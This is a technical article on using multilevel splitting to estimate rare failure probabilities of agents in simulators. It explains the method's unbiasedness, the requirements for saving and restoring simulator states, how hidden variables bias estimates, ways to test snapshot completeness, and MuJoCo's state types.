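# Saving, restoring and repeating simulator states: what multilevel splitting needs to estimate rare agent failures

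## What splitting is and what it asks of a simulator

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of an event so rare that ordinary repeated simulation would almost never produce it. It copies simulated runs that have come close to the event, continues each copy separately, and computes the probability from the fraction of runs that get from each stage of closeness to the next. According to *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021), Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951, in work on particles passing through a nuclear shield, and credited it to von Neumann. Shielding was still its main use half a century later, but engineers had also applied it to data losses in telecommunication networks and near-collisions between aircraft, according to *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin,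 2006).

The same method can estimate how often an agent fails. An episode is one simulated run of an agent in its environment, from the start to a time limit or a terminal event. The agent may be a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model that works with software tools. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) describes an episode in the usual formal way. The environment draws an initial state, the agent picks an action using its policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state), the environment draws the next state, and so on for a fixed number of steps. Some episodes contain a failure, such as a robot striking a person or a coding agent deleting a database. The failure probability, p, is the chance that an episode drawn from the assumed model of the environment and agent contains the failure. Any errors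 in that model carry over into the estimate of p.

Very small values of p can still matter. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ would occur thousands of times a day at this volume. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that if more than a billion users ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability could produce many failures.

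### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

The direct way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo, which runs N independent episodes and takes the fraction that fail. This estimate is correct on average. The problem is its variance, which is p(1 − p)/N because each episode fails with probability p. When p is small, the size of the error relative to p is more useful, so we divide the variance by p² to get the relative variance, (1 − p)/(pN). Its square root is the relative error.

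With p = 10⁻⁶ and a million episodes, the relative error is 100%, and there is a 37% chance that no episode fails. The number of episodes needed for a fixed relative error grows in proportion to 1/p.

Importance sampling, the main alternative to splitting, changes the probabilities in the simulation so that failures become common, then corrects for the change with weights. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that the main difficulty is finding a good way to change the probabilities. Splitting does not change them, so the agent and the environment behave as they always would, and the tester only decides which runs to copy and which to drop.

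### Splitting with fixed levels

Splitting needs a score, a number that says how close a run has come to failure, and an increasing series of levels, which are thresholds on that score. The last level marks the failure itself. For a delivery robot the score could be the distance to the nearest pedestrian with its sign reversed, so that it rises to zero at a collision. A run whose score has reached a high level has also reached every lower one, so the failure probability factors into

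p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K,

where p₁ is the chance that an episode reaches the first level, and each later p_k is the chance that an episode which has reached level k − 1 goes on to reach level k. The factors can be moderate even when p is tiny.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the tester chooses the levels in advance. With M runs at every stage, this version works as follows.

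1. Start M episodes and run each one until its score first crosses level 1 or the episode ends.
2. At each first crossing, save a snapshot, a record of the run's state at that moment. Drop the runs that ended without crossing.
3. Draw M times at random, with replacement, from the saved snapshots. For each draw, restore the snapshot, which means putting a simulator and agent back into the recorded state. Runs that continue from the same snapshot are clones.
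4. Continue every run with new random numbers until it crosses the next level or ends. Save snapshots at the new crossings, draw again, and repeat up to the last level.
5. Divide the number of successes at each stage by M and multiply the fractions together. The product is the estimate. If no run crosses some level, the estimate is zero.

Suppose p = 10⁻⁶, M = 1,000, and there are six levels, placed so that each conditional probability is 0.1. About 100 of the first 1,000 episodes reach level 1. The tester draws 1,000 times from those 100 snapshots, so each snapshot yields about ten clones, and about 100 of the continued runs reach level 2. Success counts of 96, 108, 101, 89, 112 and 97 over the six stages would give an estimate of 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

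López and Azarbahram approximate the relative variance by summing (1 − p_k)/(p_k M) over the stages. Each stage here contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, so the six stages total 0.054, which corresponds to a relative error of about 23%. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 18.5 million episodes for the same error, while splitting used 6,000 trials, none longer than a full episode. A plain Monte Carlo run of 6,000 episodes would have a 0.6% chance of containing even one failure.

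These figures are optimistic because the formula treats the stages as independent. A formula in L'Ecuyer and colleagues that makes the same assumption but keeps the smaller terms gives 0.055. In practice, clones share a history and some snapshots are much more dangerous than others, so the true variance may be well above either number. Six levels is close to a sensible choice. Under the same assumption, the most efficient conditional probability is e⁻², or about 0.135, which means about seven levels for p = 10⁻⁶.

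Keeping M constant is called fixed effort. The older alternative, fixed splitting, copies each run that reaches a level a set number of times. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues showed in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that with too many copies the number of runs explodes, and with too few the advantage over plain simulation disappears. In their simplest setting, the right number is the reciprocal of the conditional probability, so that on average one copy reaches the next level. Since nobody knows that probability beforehand, fixed effort is usually the safer choice, but it needs more memory. All runs of a stage must finish before the tester can draw from their snapshots, so the snapshots must be stored together, whereas fixed splitting can follow one run and its descendants to the end while holding at most one snapshot per level. A hundred snapshots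 take up little space for a board game but much more for a virtual machine.

### Why the product is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true value. Splitting gives an unbiased estimate, which is not obvious because the later stages all start from whatever snapshots the earlier ones produced.

The argument depends on the full state, which is everything that, together with future random inputs, determines how a run continues. This includes the agent's own memory. Let h(x) be the probability that an episode in full state x goes on to fail. After each stage, the quantity of interest is the product of the success fractions so far, multiplied by the average of h over the snapshots just saved. We can't compute this quantity because h is unknown, but we can follow its expected value from stage to stage.

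Before the first stage, the tracked quantity is p, the average of h over the starting states. Drawing snapshots at random does not change the expected value of h. A run continued from state x either crosses the next level, in some new state x′, or ends without failing. By the rules of probability, h(x) equals the average of h(x′) over these outcomes, with zero for the runs that end. So the sum of h(x′) over the runs that crossed, divided by M, has an expected value equal to the average of h before the stage began. This sum divided by M is also the new success fraction times the average of h over the new snapshots, so the tracked quantity keeps the same expected value through every stage. After the last stage, all the surviving runs have failed, so h is 1 for each of them and the tracked quantity equals the estimate, whose expected value is therefore p.

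L'Ecuyer and colleagues give a shorter induction, taken from Garvels (2000). It uses the entrance distribution, which is the distribution of states in which episodes first cross a given level, and treats each success fraction as having the right expected value given the earlier counts. Hodgson and colleagues report that Amrein and Künsch (2011) found and fixed a problem in Garvels's argument, and that the repaired proof also covers fixed effort. The argument needs care because a stage with unusually many successes may have started from unusually dangerous snapshots, which affects later stages, and because the individual fractions can be biased even though their product is not.

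The estimate is unbiased whatever score is used, but a bad score makes it erratic. In numerical experiments by Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), reported in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, the confidence intervals from different scores overlapped only when the number of repetitions was large enough. Specialists call this "apparent bias". A tester who sees it could easily mistake a problem with the score for a fault in the simulator, or the reverse.

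### The two requirements

López and Azarbahram name two properties that a simulator must have. Restartability means that one can pause the simulator at an intermediate time and resume it from its current state. Independent continuation means that after each restart the simulator can generate the future with fresh randomness, independent of the other restarts. They call both properties mild and say that the vast majority of simulators in communication network studies have them. The properties are much harder to assume for agents, because the state is spread over the environment, the agent and any tools it is using.

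The proof uses each of these properties. The function h takes the saved state as its argument, so the snapshot must be complete. If it omits something that affects the future, such as the agent's notes on what it has already tried, the restored run may have a different chance of failing from the original run, and the equality between stages no longer holds. The equality also requires a fresh continuation, one that uses random numbers independent of the past and of the other clones. Independence from the past keeps the average correct. Correlation among the clones within a stage does not by itself bias the average, because expected values add up whether or not the terms are independent, but it can greatly increase the variance.

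Text generation by a language model is one of the easiest cases, because the saved state is only the prompt and the text so far. Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, a relative of splitting in which every run carries a probability weight. At fixed checkpoints they sort partly written responses into bins by how likely each seems to end in the target behaviour. Within each bin they copy some responses, drop others, and adjust the weights to keep the bin's total weight the same. Each copy continues by sampling further words from the unchanged model, and the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. The state of an agent that edits files or talks to a server is not this compact.

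Where the starting states come from also matters. The milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024 for testing dangerous capabilities, resembles splitting. It divides a task into ordered subtasks, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared this method with 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks, taking 100 samples per milestone. When they counted any correct final answer as a success, the milestone estimates were consistently too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the actual success rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval. The agents could solve tasks without passing every milestone in the prescribed order. Levels on a single score avoid this error, since no run can reach the top threshold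 while staying below a lower one.

Prepared starting states raise a separate problem. In the original milestone method, the agent could start from a human-written solution rather than a state from its own episodes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on an agent's risk from tests of this kind. The bounds carry over to deployment only if the success probabilities measured from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states the agent reaches in use, regardless of what happened earlier. The paper states that the tests do not check this assumption. Splitting does not need it, because every snapshot comes from an episode the agent ran itself, but splitting does require a way to take those snapshots.

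### Adaptive splitting

Levels are hard to choose in advance when nobody knows how the scores will spread, so adaptive splitting sets them from the runs themselves. In the version that Bréhier and colleagues analyse, the tester runs n episodes to their end and records the highest score in each. The k-th lowest of these maxima becomes the level. The tester discards every run whose maximum is at or below the level and replaces each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy follows the survivor's path up to the first moment its score exceeded the level, then continues with independent random numbers. If K runs were discarded, the tester multiplies the estimate by (n − K)/n. The tester repeats these steps until the level passes the failure threshold, then multiplies the estimate by the fraction of the remaining runs that failed.

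In a simulation that moves in discrete steps, a copy may never rise above the point where it branched, so its maximum ties with its parent's. Such ties can make K exceed k. Bréhier and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of runs, provided that the algorithm drops all tied runs together and counts a crossing only when a run strictly exceeds the level. L'Ecuyer and colleagues mention that an earlier adaptive scheme was biased. In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader (2014) showed for a related version that, with many samples, adaptive levels give estimates as precise as those from fixed levels in the best possible positions.

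With fixed levels, the tester can save the simulator's state when a run crosses a level. With adaptive levels, however, the branching point is known only after the parent run has finished, so the tester must have saved snapshots along the way, for instance at each new highest score, or have some other way to return to that point.

### Four grades of access

How much of this is possible depends on what the simulator lets a tester do.

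| Access | What the tester can do | Method available |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | Save the full state during an episode and return to it | Splitting as described above |
| Replay by seed | Rerun an episode from the start with its recorded inputs and seeds, then switch to new random numbers at the branching point | Splitting, at the cost of repeating the early part of each run |
| Set the inputs of whole episodes only | Fix the initial conditions and random inputs before the start | Splitting on the inputs instead of on partial runs |
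| Run only | Start episodes and observe them | Plain Monte Carlo |

A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator and determines its whole sequence. A simulator is a black box if its users cannot read or set its internal state. A black box may still accept seeds or inputs, so knowing that a simulator is a black box is not enough to tell which row of the table applies.

In reinforcement learning, Mhammedi and colleagues similarly distinguish the standard setting, in which a learner sees only whole trajectories, from "local simulator access", in which it can return to any state it has already visited. They prove that this access allows efficient learning in problems where earlier guarantees needed stronger assumptions. They study training, but returning to a visited state is the ability in the table's first row.

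Splitting takes a different form when the tester sets whole inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one such algorithm. It scores a population of complete inputs, discards those below a threshold, and duplicates the rest. It then alters the duplicates with a Markov chain Monte Carlo step, a random change designed to preserve the distribution of inputs above the threshold. The algorithm never has to stop a run partway. An episode can fit this scheme if inputs that the tester controls fully determine it.

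People use the word "deterministic" for two separate properties. A simulator is repeatable if it gives the same trajectory each time from the same state, inputs and seed. It has deterministic dynamics if no random input enters after the start, so that only the initial conditions vary. A simulated card game that shuffles with a pseudorandom generator during play is repeatable but does not have deterministic dynamics. This suits splitting well because the tester can go back to any moment and change the seed there. A driving simulator with scripted traffic and a fixed controller may have deterministic dynamics, in which case every clone repeats its parent's trajectory and cloning gains nothing.

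Even an agent with no deliberate randomness may not be repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software tasks. Some runs used temperature 0, where a language model should always choose its most probable next word. Their success rate still varied between passes over the tasks, with a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points. Across the study, runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and went on to different solution strategies. Rerunning such an agent from the start therefore won't reliably return it to the point where a tester wants to branch.

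## What a complete snapshot must contain

The proof that splitting is unbiased treats the chance of failure as a function h(x) of the full state x. For this to make sense, x must fix that chance no matter how the run arrived there. Probability theory calls this the Markov property: once we know the present state of a process, its past adds nothing to the prediction of its future. If X_t is the state at time t and H_t is the whole history up to t, then

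P(future | X_t, H_t) = P(future | X_t).

A snapshot is complete if its contents satisfy this equation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple case where the equation fails. A robot's camera image does not show how fast the robot is moving, so two identical images can lead to different next states after the same action. Adding the previous image would improve the prediction of the next state, so the current image is not the full state.

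Textbooks usually state the Markov property for the environment alone and take the agent's action as given. Splitting requires the combined state of the environment and the agent to have this property, because a coding agent's next command depends on what it has read and written so far.

The algorithm that López and Azarbahram describe stores all the simulator state required for restarting, but the tester has to work out what that is. Saving everything in memory would be safe but wasteful. In *Persistent Computational State*, Lin (2026) studied generative world models, neural networks that produce video of an environment in response to actions. They can therefore serve as simulators. Lin defines the necessary state as the smallest part of the running program's state that lets a restored run continue, within a chosen tolerance, as if it had never stopped. Anything the program can recompute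 may be left out. One model kept its last rendered frame in memory but didn't need it for restoring, and leaving it out cut the record from 2.95 megabytes to 185 kilobytes. With fixed effort, such a reduction adds up over all the snapshots of a stage.

### Parts that are easy to miss

Much of the state that snapshots omit belongs to the agent. A recurrent neural network carries its memory of the episode from step to step in a vector of numbers. Game-playing agents often receive a stack of the last few frames so that they can detect motion. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which restores simulator states to explore difficult games and robot tasks, saves that stack together with the emulator's state. A classical controller with an integral term also has memory, because it adds up past errors. Two robots with the same position and speed can therefore apply different forces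 if one of them has been off course for longer.

The software between the simulator and the agent may also hold state. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a training method that branches from saved states, saves the running statistics that its software uses to normalise observations. Without them, the agent would receive different numbers for the same physical situation.

Snapshots also often omit delayed signals. If a sensor reading takes half a second to arrive, the readings already on their way are part of the state. Simulink, a widely used program for simulating engineered systems, offers both a log of a model's block states and a fuller record called the operating point. According to MathWorks' *Save Block States and Simulation Operating Points*, the log omits the contents of delay blocks, the states of Stateflow charts (diagrams of a system's operating modes) and the state of the numerical solver,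 among other things.

A complete snapshot must include variables that will affect the future but have not yet had a visible effect. For example, a pedestrian who has decided to cross but has not moved yet looks just like one who is waiting. If the simulator has already drawn that decision, the snapshot must include it. It must also include scenario parameters that the simulator draws at the start and never shows, such as the friction of the floor or a weak motor. In simulated robot-hand tasks, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* saves the seed that fixes the positions of the object and the target, as well as flags such as whether the hand has already touched the target surface.

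The state a snapshot must contain can predate the episode. *AndroidFlux* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate phones can recover from errors, tried to recreate 80 error states by replaying the recorded actions from the start of each task. In 15 cases this led to a different state, mainly because of state left over from earlier tasks. For example, some menus list apps by recent use, so the same tap could open a different app.

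If episodes have a time limit, a snapshot must include the clocks and counters that track it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that states which differ only in their remaining time look identical to an agent that cannot see the clock, even though their futures differ. In splitting, if the step counter resets to zero on every restore, each clone gets a full new episode in which to fail. Over six stages, a chain of clones could run for six times the limit, and the estimated failure probability would be too high.

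A snapshot must also include any history needed to compute the score or detect a failure. In adaptive splitting, a clone must inherit the maximum score its parent had reached by the branching point. If that maximum is reset, a clone that has moved back from danger may rank too low and be dropped. Similarly, if a test counts a deleted database as a failure only when the user had forbidden the deletion, the snapshot must record whether the user forbade it.

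Finally, the parts must come from the same moment. *Belayer* (2026), a system that recovers agents after crashes during training, requires this of the files, the running processes and the language model's context. If a tester combines the files from step 40 with the conversation from step 38, the result may be a state that no episode would reach, even though each part is genuine.

### What a missing variable does to the estimate

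A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a hidden fault is present in 10% of episodes and stays for the whole episode. An episode reaches the level with probability 0.5 if the fault is present and 0.05 if it is absent. After that, failure follows with probability 0.2 with the fault and 0.002 without it. The true failure probability is

p = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.01009.

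Episodes reach the level 9.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05). Of the episodes that reach it, 0.05/0.095 or about 53% have the fault, compared with 10% at the start, because episodes with the fault reach the level ten times as often. The estimate depends on how the restore handles the fault.

| On restore, the fault is | Chance of failure after the level | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| as it was in the saved run | 0.1062 | 0.01009 |
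| redrawn with its original probability of 0.1 | 0.0218 | 0.00207 |
| always absent | 0.002 | 0.00019 |
| always present | 0.2 | 0.019 |

Redrawing the fault on restore makes the estimate almost five times too low, even if the redraw works the same way as the simulator's draw at the start of every episode, because it discards what reaching the level revealed about the fault. Resetting the fault to absent, which happens if the restore loads default values, makes the estimate 53 times too low.

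More trials do not correct either error. With a million trials at each stage, the version that redraws the fault would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.00204 to 0.00210, which is far from the true value.

Redrawing the hidden variable can make the estimate too low or too high. Let a be the chance of reaching the level and b the chance of failing afterwards, both as functions of that variable. The true probability is the average of a × b, while redrawing gives the average of a times the average of b. The first minus the second is the covariance of a and b. The estimate is therefore too low if the variable raises both chances, as the fault does, and too high if it raises one and lowers the other. For example, a slow, hesitant robot might often come close to pedestrians but seldom hit one. Underestimates are probably more common, because levels are meant to pick out dangerous runs,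 and they are also worse for safety.

If a snapshot omits the fault and every restore redraws it, the error in the estimated failure probability grows with the number of levels. Suppose a tenth of runs have the fault and there are six levels, the last of which is the failure itself. A run passes each level with probability 0.5 if it has the fault and 0.05 if it does not. The true failure probability is about 0.0016, and nearly all of it comes from runs with the fault. With the fault redrawn at every restore, the success rate at each level is 0.095, so the estimate is 0.095⁶, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than 2,000 times too low.

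Real agents show similar effects. *Returning to Development States* (2026) stopped a coding agent partway through a task with a warehouse database and started new agents from the saved point. When the restored state contained the changes to the code but not the database, none of five agents succeeded, the same as from a clean start. With a full snapshot of the machine, four of five did. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the program that checked the result needed the database, which explains the difference. On another task, agents that started from the code changes alone, or from replayed commands, succeeded on all four seeds, so a missing component does not always matter.

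Even the full snapshots in that experiment would be incomplete for splitting. The experiment restored the machine but gave it to a new agent, which had to find out what work remained. This is reasonable if the aim is to finish the task, but to estimate the original agent's failure probability, splitting must also restore that agent's memory.

### Redrawing a hidden variable correctly

A tester may be unable to save a hidden variable because the simulator doesn't expose it, or because the starting point comes from a real system's log that doesn't include it. Redrawing the variable is still valid if it uses the right distribution. In the example, if a restore makes the fault present with probability 0.526, the calculation is 0.526 × 0.2 + 0.474 × 0.002 = 0.1062, and multiplying by 0.095 gives the correct answer, 0.01009.

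The general rule is to draw hidden variables from their posterior, their distribution given everything observed so far. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (Jiang, 2025) uses the standard name, the belief state. If τ is the history of observations and actions up to time t, the belief state gives each hidden state s the probability P(s_t = s | τ). Splitting stays unbiased if the draws are exact, because averaging h over the posterior leaves the expected value unchanged. If the score depends on a hidden quantity, crossing the level is evidence about that quantity, so the posterior must also condition on the crossing.

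Jiang also argues against loading saved hidden values where they are available, because a policy trained that way may learn to rely on information it would not have in reality. This concern does not apply to splitting, which tests a fixed agent that sees only its usual observations, so loading the saved values is safe and exact.

For timers, the correct distribution is easy to work out. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, simulate systems whose parts fail and recover after random times. In one example, a power supply fails at a time distributed uniformly between 9.8 and 12 units after it starts. If it is still working after 11 units, the time left until it fails is uniform between 0 and 1. A restore may redraw the timer from that range but not from the original one, which would give the supply at least 9.8 more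 units before it fails. Dengler and colleagues redraw timers because this lets the copies differ more and reduces the variance. They do not redraw the time left until the end of the simulation, because it is part of the state and has no distribution.

Another option is for the snapshot to store the probability of each value of the hidden variable instead of the value itself. *Marginalization for rare event simulation in switching diffusions* (Goswami and Le Gland, 2014) considers a system that moves randomly and switches between hidden modes. The system seldom reaches the critical region in its normal mode, but reaches it easily in a degraded mode that it rarely enters. Ordinary splitting might never sample the degraded mode. If the probability of entering it is 1 in 10,000 per episode, a first stage of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of missing it. Goswami and Le Gland instead compute the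 probability of each mode from the path so far and update it as the run continues. The visible position and these probabilities together are Markov, so splitting remains valid. Goswami and Le Gland also prove that the limiting variance is no larger than it is with sampled modes. However, the update requires the system's equations, which few testers of complex agents have.

### Choosing an approximate sampler

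Most simulators are too complex for testers to compute an exact posterior over their hidden values. Testers could run the simulator repeatedly with random hidden values and keep only the runs whose observations match the history, but Jiang notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the history, even with few possible observations. Testers therefore use approximate samplers. Jiang asks how to choose the best of several candidate samplers when one can only draw samples from them, and assumes that one of the candidates is correct.

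Latent-state-based selection compares the hidden states directly. The tester runs ordinary episodes and records the histories and the hidden states that occurred. For each history and each pair of candidates, the tester draws many hidden states from both candidates and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of draws apart. The classifier labels the real hidden state and one new draw from each candidate. Over many histories, the average label for the correct candidate's draws should equal the average label for the real states. The tester finds each candidate's largest gap between these averages against any rival, and selects the candidate for which that gap is smallest.

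Jiang proves that, with high probability, the selected sampler is within ε of the true posterior in total variation, averaged over histories. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The number of histories needed grows as 1/ε² and only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

Observation-based selection applies the same procedure to the next observation. Each candidate supplies a hidden state, the simulator takes one step, and the classifier compares the resulting observation with the real one. This ignores hidden variables that don't affect anything visible, which helps if the simulator has many of them. But the guarantee is weaker, because a sampler can predict the next observation correctly and still be wrong about the hidden state.

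How this affects an estimate depends on how the run continues. The natural way is to draw the hidden state once and let the simulator run, but it can also be redrawn after every step from the history so far. The table gives Jiang's bounds on the average error in h for an episode of H steps that restarts at step t, when the agent under test also generates the histories.

| Selection by | Draw once, then run | Redraw after every step |
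|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | ε | ε × (H − t) |
| Next observation | no guarantee | ε × (H − t) |

A sampler can pass the observation test and still lead to a wrong estimate. Suppose the hidden fault has no effect on the next observation and begins to matter ten steps later. A sampler that redraws the fault with probability 0.1 passes the test perfectly, but a run that draws the fault once and continues gives the estimate of 0.00207. If the sampler handles later histories well, redrawing at every step would correct the estimate once the history contained evidence of the fault. But redrawing also repeats the sampler's mistakes. In Jiang's illustration, a sampler that always predicts an event at the next step causes one false event if used once, and an event at every step if used repeatedly.

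All these bounds are weak for rare events because they hold on average over ordinary histories, while splitting restarts only from the few that reached a level. An average error of ε guarantees only that the estimate of p is off by at most about ε. For a relative error of 10% at p = 10⁻⁶, ε would have to be 10⁻⁷, and the selection procedure would need on the order of 10¹⁴ histories, ignoring constants and logarithms. Plain Monte Carlo needs 10⁸ episodes for the same accuracy. A selected sampler may work much better than its bound, but the tester would need other evidence for that, which a complete snapshot makes unnecessary.

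### Testing whether a snapshot is complete

A common check is to save the state, run the simulator for a while, restore, read the state again and compare the two records. MagBotSim's *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, the documentation of a robot simulator, gives code that saves an array of numbers, takes five random steps, restores the array and prints whether the two arrays agree. This catches errors in writing and reading the array. But a variable that was never in the array is missing from both sides of the comparison, so a simulator that loses the hidden fault on every restore would still pass.

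Comparing screenshots has the same weakness, because a hidden configuration file can change while the screen stays the same. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) raises this problem in studying whether agents that operate computers can return to an earlier state after a mistake. It counts a recovery as successful only if the screen matches and the remaining actions of the original run, replayed from the recovered state, still complete the task. The study first replays each recorded run several times and keeps it only if it succeeds every time. Otherwise, a failure could come from an unreliable environment rather than a bad recovery.

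A stricter test compares an interrupted run with an unbroken one. Climate modellers do this routinely, because their simulations run for months and must survive interruptions. According to NCAR's *Restarting a Run*, a restarted model should produce exactly the output it would have produced without stopping. CIME's *Testing*, the manual for a software framework used by several climate models, describes the standard test. One run lasts 11 days of simulated time and writes a restart file on day 6. Another starts from that file and runs for the remaining 5 days. The outputs on day 11 must be identical. In a variant, the unbroken run writes no restart file, which would also reveal whether saving the state disturbs the simulation. CIME separately tests whether two identical runs give identical results. It makes sense to run this test first, because otherwise a mismatch after a restart could have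 a cause other than the snapshot.

To check that a snapshot of an agent run is complete, the tester saves it, including the state of the random generators, and lets the run continue to its end. The tester then restores the snapshot and repeats the rest of the run with the same random numbers. Every observation, action and score should match the first run.

MathWorks' *Specify Initial State for Simulation* demonstrates the test on a model of a car whose rear wheels follow the front wheels after a delay. A ten-second simulation stopped at five seconds matched the unbroken run when it resumed from the full operating point. It diverged when it resumed from the ordinary log of block states, because the log omitted the delay's contents.

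A test that restores a snapshot immediately after saving it can miss a variable that the restore ignores, because the variable may still be in memory with the right value. The simulator should therefore do something else between saving and restoring. Lin drove each world model through a different sequence before restoring, and also restored snapshots in a new process that shared only a file with the old one. All of these continuations were identical to the unbroken runs.

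The comparison should also be exact wherever the simulator allows it. In Lin's test of one world model, images after a complete restore had a similarity of 1.000 with those of the unbroken run. Restoring the last image without the random generator gave 0.983, and restoring nothing gave 0.941, so a test that accepted anything above 0.9 would have passed all three.

To find out which components matter, Lin leaves out one at a time and checks whether the continuation changes. If two components hold the same information, leaving out either one changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary. Lin's procedure therefore adds components back until the continuation matches. A component can also seem unnecessary because the restore never reads the snapshot, so as a control Lin puts a wrong value in the snapshot and checks that the continuation gets worse.

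Testers should also take their snapshots where splitting takes them. Suppose the restore always sets the hidden fault to absent. A snapshot from a run without the fault passes the test, and 90% of ordinary runs have no fault, so ten snapshots from the start of ten episodes would all pass with probability 35%. At the splitting level, 53% of runs have the fault, so the chance that ten snapshots all lack it is 0.06%. Testers should also let the runs continue to the end, since a missing variable may have no effect for many steps.

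Some agents and simulators cannot repeat a run exactly, so they need a statistical test. The tester picks an outcome common enough for plain Monte Carlo, such as reaching a moderate level of the score, and estimates its probability from uninterrupted episodes. The tester then runs new episodes, stops each one at an earlier level, restores it from its snapshot and continues it once with new random numbers. Because each snapshot is continued exactly once, no run is copied or dropped, and the two groups should reach the outcome equally often. A difference larger than sampling error indicates that the restore has changed the runs.

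In the fault example, failure is common enough to serve as the outcome. About 101 of 10,000 unbroken episodes would fail, compared with about 21 if the restore redraws the fault and 2 if the restore removes it. Differences that large are obvious, but detecting a 10% error in the chance of failure after reaching the level takes about 13,000 snapshots in each group, for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Small errors also compound, so if each of six restores lowers the chance of reaching the next level by 5%, the final estimate is 26% too low.

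Restored and uninterrupted runs can match at a moderate level even if the snapshot omits a variable that matters only close to failure. The tester can therefore repeat the test at every level in order, letting some runs continue through the crossing without a restore and comparing them with their restored clones. The chance of reaching the next level is moderate by design, so each comparison needs relatively few runs. Following both groups for more than one level, where the compute budget allows, gives a missing variable more time to affect the results.

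## Saving and restoring physics engines and game emulators

A physics engine computes motion in short time steps. At each step it uses the current positions and velocities to find which objects touch and work out the forces and accelerations, then updates the positions and velocities. In the simplest mechanical systems nothing else carries over to the next step, but most engines carry more. A simulated muscle has an activation level that lags behind its command. A delayed sensor or motor needs a buffer of past values. Many engines also keep the previous step's solution as a good first guess, called the warm start, for the next step's contact forces.

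Whether a snapshot must include contacts depends on the engine. MuJoCo, which robotics researchers use widely, rebuilds its list of contacts from the positions at every step, so it has no contacts to save. According to its documentation, it also assumes that every object recovers its shape before the next contact. With a real soft object, if you push a finger in, pull it back quickly and push again, the second push should feel different because the dent is still there. An engine that simulated the dent would have to save it.

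### MuJoCo's state types

MuJoCo keeps a scene's description in a structure called mjModel and everything that changes over time in another called mjData. The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation contrasts this with most simulators, which spread their state over many software objects. Version 3.11, from July 2026, has four state types, each containing the one before.

| State type | What it adds |
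|---|---|
| Physics | Positions, velocities, actuator activations, and the history buffer for delayed sensors and actuators |
| Full physics | Simulated time, and the state of any plugins |
| Integration | The user's inputs (motor commands, applied forces, positions of externally moved bodies, switches for constraints, a block of user data) and the warm start |
| Simulation | Everything else in mjData, such as contacts, sensor readings and intermediate results |

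Splitting normally needs the integration state. It contains every input to the engine's calculation, so two copies with the same integration state produce identical results at the next step.

Saving the full physics state is often not enough, because it leaves out the user's inputs, which the engine never changes by itself. Suppose a tester models a suction gripper as a rigid link that switches on when the robot picks up a box. That switch is a user input. If a snapshot holds only the full physics state, the restored robot may drop the box, or it may hold on to one that it had already released. The result depends on the last run that used the same mjData, because restoring the snapshot leaves the fields it doesn't contain as they were. A shove that the tester applied to one robot can carry over to a clone of another in the same way.

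Many users save even less. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the training library Gymnasium, describes the state of its MuJoCo environments as positions and velocities alone. This omits any muscle activations and would also omit the history buffer, which MuJoCo added in February 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026). An older script that copies fields by name will still run on a model with delays, but its snapshots will be incomplete. Requesting the integration state by its type is safer, because that type is extended when the engine adds new state.

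The integration state is small. For a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, 30 bodies and a freely moving base, it consists of 36 position values, 35 velocity values, 29 motor commands, 35 forces on the joints, 180 numbers for forces on the bodies, 35 warm-start values and the time. At eight bytes each, these 351 numbers take up 2.8 kilobytes, so a thousand snapshots fit in 3 megabytes. The forces on the bodies make up about half of this, and a tester who never applies any can leave them out.

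Copying all of mjData is much slower, because MuJoCo allocates enough memory for the worst case. Copying only the integration state and recomputing the rest is often faster.

### What the state types leave out

None of the four types includes mjModel, which holds masses, friction coefficients and motor strengths. Robotics researchers often randomize these values before each episode so that a controller learns to cope with different conditions. A weak motor is then a property of the episode, like the hidden fault in the earlier example, but even a full copy of mjData doesn't contain it. Running the clone with another episode's mjModel has the same effect as redrawing the fault. The tester must save the changed parameters with each snapshot and write them back on restore. Parallel MuJoCo runs usually share one mjModel across all threads, which is unsuitable when the parameters differ between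 runs.

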